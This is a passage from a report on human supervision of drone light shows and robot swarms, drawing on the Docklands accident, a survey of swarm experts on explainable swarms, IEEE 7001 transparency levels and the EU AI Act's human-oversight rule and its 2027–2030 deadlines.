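This matters for deciding when an alert should sound. Suppose the wind exceeds the limit in 50 of every 1,000 shows, and one of those 50 ends in a serious accident. Accident reports would cover that show but not the other 49. An alert that stopped the show every time would prevent the accident but also interrupt 49 shows that would have ended safely, which may be justified above a crowd. If the alert instead left the decision to the pilot, pilots would soon learn that exceeding the limit was nearly always harmless, which is the problem Norman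 described with extra alarms.

Researchers could recreate the Docklands launch in a simulator, giving some crews the original screen and others the same screen with a spoken warning or a summary of the position errors added to it. Comparing how long the crews took to stop the show would test the alert far better than relying on what the original crew believed they would have done.

### From light shows to self-organising swarms

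The official reports call both fleets swarms, but the drones at Docklands did not coordinate with one another. Each flew its own list of timed waypoints, and the drones, sometimes 1.5 metres apart, avoided collisions only by keeping to their planned positions and times. Some of the lessons are therefore hard to apply to swarms whose robots do coordinate.

In a light show, software can measure how far each drone has strayed because every drone has a planned position. Drones that follow local rules have no planned positions, so software could compare each one with its neighbours instead. That comparison would miss the problem at Docklands if the wind pushed every drone the same way, because the spacing and headings would look normal while the whole swarm drifted out of its area. The display would need an outside reference, such as the swarm's track over the ground or the wind.

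A check like the one Orlando needed would also be harder for a swarm that runs on local rules. Before a drone show, software can compare 500 flight paths with a map. A swarm that runs on local rules has no planned paths to compare, and if someone loads the wrong settings, each robot will still work properly and follow its rules. Software would have to simulate the swarm to find out what the settings would make it do.

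The delay at Docklands is not evidence against neglect benevolence either, because the show drones, unlike a flocking swarm, had no common heading to settle on. Waiting only took them into stronger wind. Early on, though, the two cases could look alike to an operator, since in both many robots are out of place and seem likely to recover on their own. The operator needs to see whether the errors are shrinking or growing. At Docklands, the number of drones in trouble rose from 45 to 123 in 30 seconds.

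## What operators, experts and standards ask for

Surveys of operators can miss needs that the operators don't know they have. Neither member of the Docklands crew knew that the screen had a wind reading, so they could not have asked a designer to make it clearer. But people who build or operate robots know about failures that no experimenter has tested, and a written rule can require a manufacturer to show something that operators would never think to request.

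### What swarm experts would ask

Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, used an online questionnaire to find out which questions a swarm should be able to answer. All 26 participants had at least a year's experience in swarm robotics. Twenty were researchers, lecturers or PhD students, and six worked in industry.

The participants read about a drone swarm that searches a settlement for survivors after a hurricane and advises where to send rescue vehicles. In one case the swarm suddenly stops on its way, and in the other it misses some of the casualties. For each case, participants suggested causes and wrote down what they would ask to diagnose the problem. The researchers sorted the answers into six categories and counted how often each came up:

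| Category | Suggested causes | Questions | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | What percentage of the robots agree? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | Is the route free of collisions? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Are the robots synchronised? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why does this group have this task? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the swarm's size? |

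More than half of the 57 questions were about consensus or the route. Participants wanted to know how many robots had detected a casualty, which features they agreed on, and whether one opinion was becoming dominant. An aggregate display of the support for each option would answer some of these questions.

The ranking depends heavily on the two cases. A swarm that stops on its way raises questions about its route, and a missed casualty about whether the robots disagreed. A case in which a drone drifted towards a crowd might have produced quite a different ranking.

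The gap between the two columns is more useful to a designer. Communication and hardware account for 35 of the 100 suggested causes but only 11 of the questions. A display based on the questions alone would show how far the robots agreed and might leave out the radio links and sensors that the same experts suspected. The categories also overlap. One question about bandwidth was counted as hardware, for example, so participants were probably more concerned about communication than the communication row shows.

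Some answers also fit a fleet better than a swarm. One participant thought the robots had stopped to charge "according to the initial plan", and others referred to a schedule that assigned groups to tasks. A swarm that follows local rules would not have such a schedule.

### What pilots and commanders wanted to know

The people who supervise robots may have different priorities from the people who build them. Researchers have consulted some of them, including van de Merwe's navigators and the pilots who tried FleetScape. The two commanders at Fort Campbell are especially informative because they had to find answers during real missions. Their difficulties fall under much the same headings as the experts' questions:

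| Type of information | Swarm experts asked | Fort Campbell commanders needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Where is the swarm now? | How many robots are still active? |
| Reason | Why this route and not another? | Has a returning drone finished its task, or has a beacon neutralised it? |
| Failure | What can the sensors not detect? | Which drones are still blocked? |
| Uncertainty | How accurate is the information that robots exchange? | Where are the robots now, if their reports are half a minute old? |
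| Next action | What if another group did this task? | Which tasks will a robot finish before it obeys a new command? |

The commanders' questions are mostly about counts, delays and individual robots, while the experts asked more about how the swarm reaches its decisions. A firefighter might instead want to know which rooms nobody has searched. Naiseh and colleagues suggest using their categories in detailed studies with other groups, which would show whether the categories also fit the questions of people outside robotics.

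The experts also saw drawbacks to explanations. One warned that reading an explanation in an emergency could delay the operator's reaction. Others expected irrelevant information to grow quickly with the size of the swarm, and asked for summaries. The paper describes an experiment by Mualla and colleagues in which people saw no explanations, an explanation from every robot, or a filtered selection. They preferred the filtered version, which also led to more trust and better understanding.

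Another expert suggested hiding explanations that no longer match the swarm's current state. The RoboLeader experiment offers some support for this, since people who also saw the age of the information accepted more wrong suggestions. But an explanation that disappears could make an operator think nothing is wrong. It would be safer to replace it with a short message such as "No current reason available. Last report 40 seconds ago."

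### What people say and what they use

Surveys and interviews are good for finding questions that a display fails to answer and learning the words operators use. They are much weaker evidence about which display will improve performance, because people may ask for information and then ignore it. Naiseh and colleagues note that this can happen with explanations that seem to get in the way of a task, and students in the vehicle-choice experiments often did without the fuller display.

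People can also undervalue information they have never had. Before Docklands, a pilot asked to rank ten possible additions to the screen might well have put a wind warning near the bottom, because most shows would have gone well without one. The pilot might also have liked a single green light for "ready", although a screen full of green did not prevent the Orlando accident.

A designer can partly avoid these problems by asking about a specific event. "What did you need to know when the launch area jammed?" is a better question than "Would you like more transparency?", because the answer is tied to a decision. The designer still has to build the display and test whether operators notice the information and act on it.

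### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from an international engineering association, lets buyers specify transparency as a requirement. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* quotes its definition, which covers information from the system "or its designers" about the causes of an action.

According to the wording quoted in that 2022 paper, the information must also be honest and in a form that is meaningful to the person who receives it. A manual can therefore count towards transparency, but an explanation can't if it is invented, even if it is fluent.

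According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the standard sets measurable levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Engineers can use the levels to assess an existing system or to specify a new one. Each group needs different information. For instance, an investigator needs a recording of what the system did, which is of little help to an operator during a flight.

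An operator counts as a user. The table gives the user levels in outline, with invented examples of what each could have meant for the drone show at Docklands:

| Level | What the user gets | Example at Docklands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No information about wind |
| 1 | Documents on how the system works and behaves | A manual page on the wind reading and the drones' limit |
| 2 | Interactive training | A simulated launch in rising wind |
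| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | "Why are the drones circling?" "Wind 9.9 m/s, limit 8." |
| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | "What if I call them all back?" "Collisions likely." |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | A wind warning before the fleet moves off, with minor errors hidden |

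A higher level is not always more useful. Levels 3 and 4 depend on the operator asking the right question, and the Docklands pilot had little time and no reason to suspect that the answer was on the screen. A manual page and an hour of training would probably have helped more than a "why?" button. Level 5 would have helped if the software had picked the right warning, but software that adapts its explanations can also hide information the operator needs. A buyer should therefore specify the situations a display must handle as well as the level it must reach.

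### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

The European Union's AI Act is a law, whereas IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard. Its human-oversight rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out in full, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Manufacturers must supply such a system in a way that enables its supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
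- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article doesn't specify how the display should be designed. It doesn't explicitly require the system to show its reasons or a forecast, although a supervisor may need both to interpret the system's output. Good SAT Level 1 information might be enough for some robots but far too little for others.

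A stop button is harder to provide for drones than for a factory machine. At Docklands, neither holding position nor landing on the spot would have been safe. The manufacturer would have to work out which state is safe at each stage of a flight, and the operator would need to see what the button will do before pressing it.

Compliance is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with these requirements. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but an on-screen warning about automation bias doesn't prove that operators remain aware of it. The experiments on decision aids suggest that a better test would be to give trained operators some wrong recommendations and measure how many they reject.

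### Which robots the law reaches, and when

Article 14 is broadly worded but does not apply directly to most of the robots discussed here. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or defence purposes, such as the system at Fort Campbell. Civilian systems can be high-risk either because they are part of a regulated product or because of what people use them for.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 14 is not one of them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* shows that Section B includes unmanned aircraft and the equipment for controlling them remotely, as well as cars, marine equipment and, since July 2026, machinery.

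Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. For machinery, which would include many ground robots, it must write new safety requirements that reflect those of the Act. So aviation law is the natural place for Europe to specify the alerts that a single pilot of many drones must receive.

The second route depends on use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services, setting priorities for them, and emergency patient triage. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a wildfire system is high-risk if it triggers the dispatch of crews or clearly recommends where to send staff, but not if it only forecasts how the fire will spread. By that logic, software that tells rescuers which casualty to reach first would probably be high-risk, even when its information comes from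 drones. But the classification isn't settled. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, says the Commission's guidelines of May 2026 were a draft and will not be binding even in their final form.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need to show compliance. The new dates are:

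- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk as part of a product, and for the new machinery requirements
- **2 August 2030** for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities

Other systems on the market before the first two dates must comply only if their design changes significantly. A fire brigade could therefore use an existing dispatch system until August 2030 without meeting the oversight rule, and a private rescue company could use one for longer.

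### Explanations that nobody can check

*Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a November 2026 report for the Dutch research project STEADFAST, questions how much such rules achieve. STEADFAST develops human-swarm teams for soldiers and emergency services. Anthony Longo reviewed the literature selectively for the report and ran no experiment, so his objection rests on argument and other people's studies.

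The objection is the "transparency fallacy" mentioned earlier, in which an operator receives an explanation but can't check or contest it. This could happen with one of the report's own examples, a display that justifies a rescue priority with "85% thermal match and motion anomaly". The explanation is short, but an operator who can't see the thermal image can't tell a casualty from a warm engine. If the operator also can't change the priority, they can do little except confirm it.

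The problem is more serious in medical triage by drone. Longo cites a study in which drones' estimates of heart rate were off by 14.3 beats per minute overall and failed in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone affected the results. If the screen shows only one category and one confidence score, the operator can't see which of these problems applies to the person on the ground. The log then records that a human approved the category, and the operator may be blamed for an error that nobody could have spotted from the screen.

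Article 14 partly answers this objection, because it requires the power to override and stop a system as well as the ability to understand it. But an override is of little use to someone who has no evidence that the machine is wrong. Longo cites Sterz and colleagues, who give four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. A display can provide much of the knowledge and some of the power. Oversight also depends on training, working hours and the pressure to keep a show on schedule, which a display cannot fix.

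Requirements are still useful, and Longo does not treat any of this as a reason not to have them. An operator can't contest a decision without some account of how the system reached it, and engineers find it much easier to build that account in from the start than to add it later. Requirements also matter when a manufacturer has other priorities. After Docklands, the ATSB could only recommend a wind alert, not require one.

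A rule can require a display to do more than show a reason. For triage, it could require that the operator be able to open the image behind each label, see which readings are missing or inferred, correct the label, and watch the priority change. An inspector could test each of those steps with real operators and a few deliberately wrong labels. The rule could also require the station to record what was on the screen at each decision. Investigators had that record at Docklands only because the pilot had chosen to make one.
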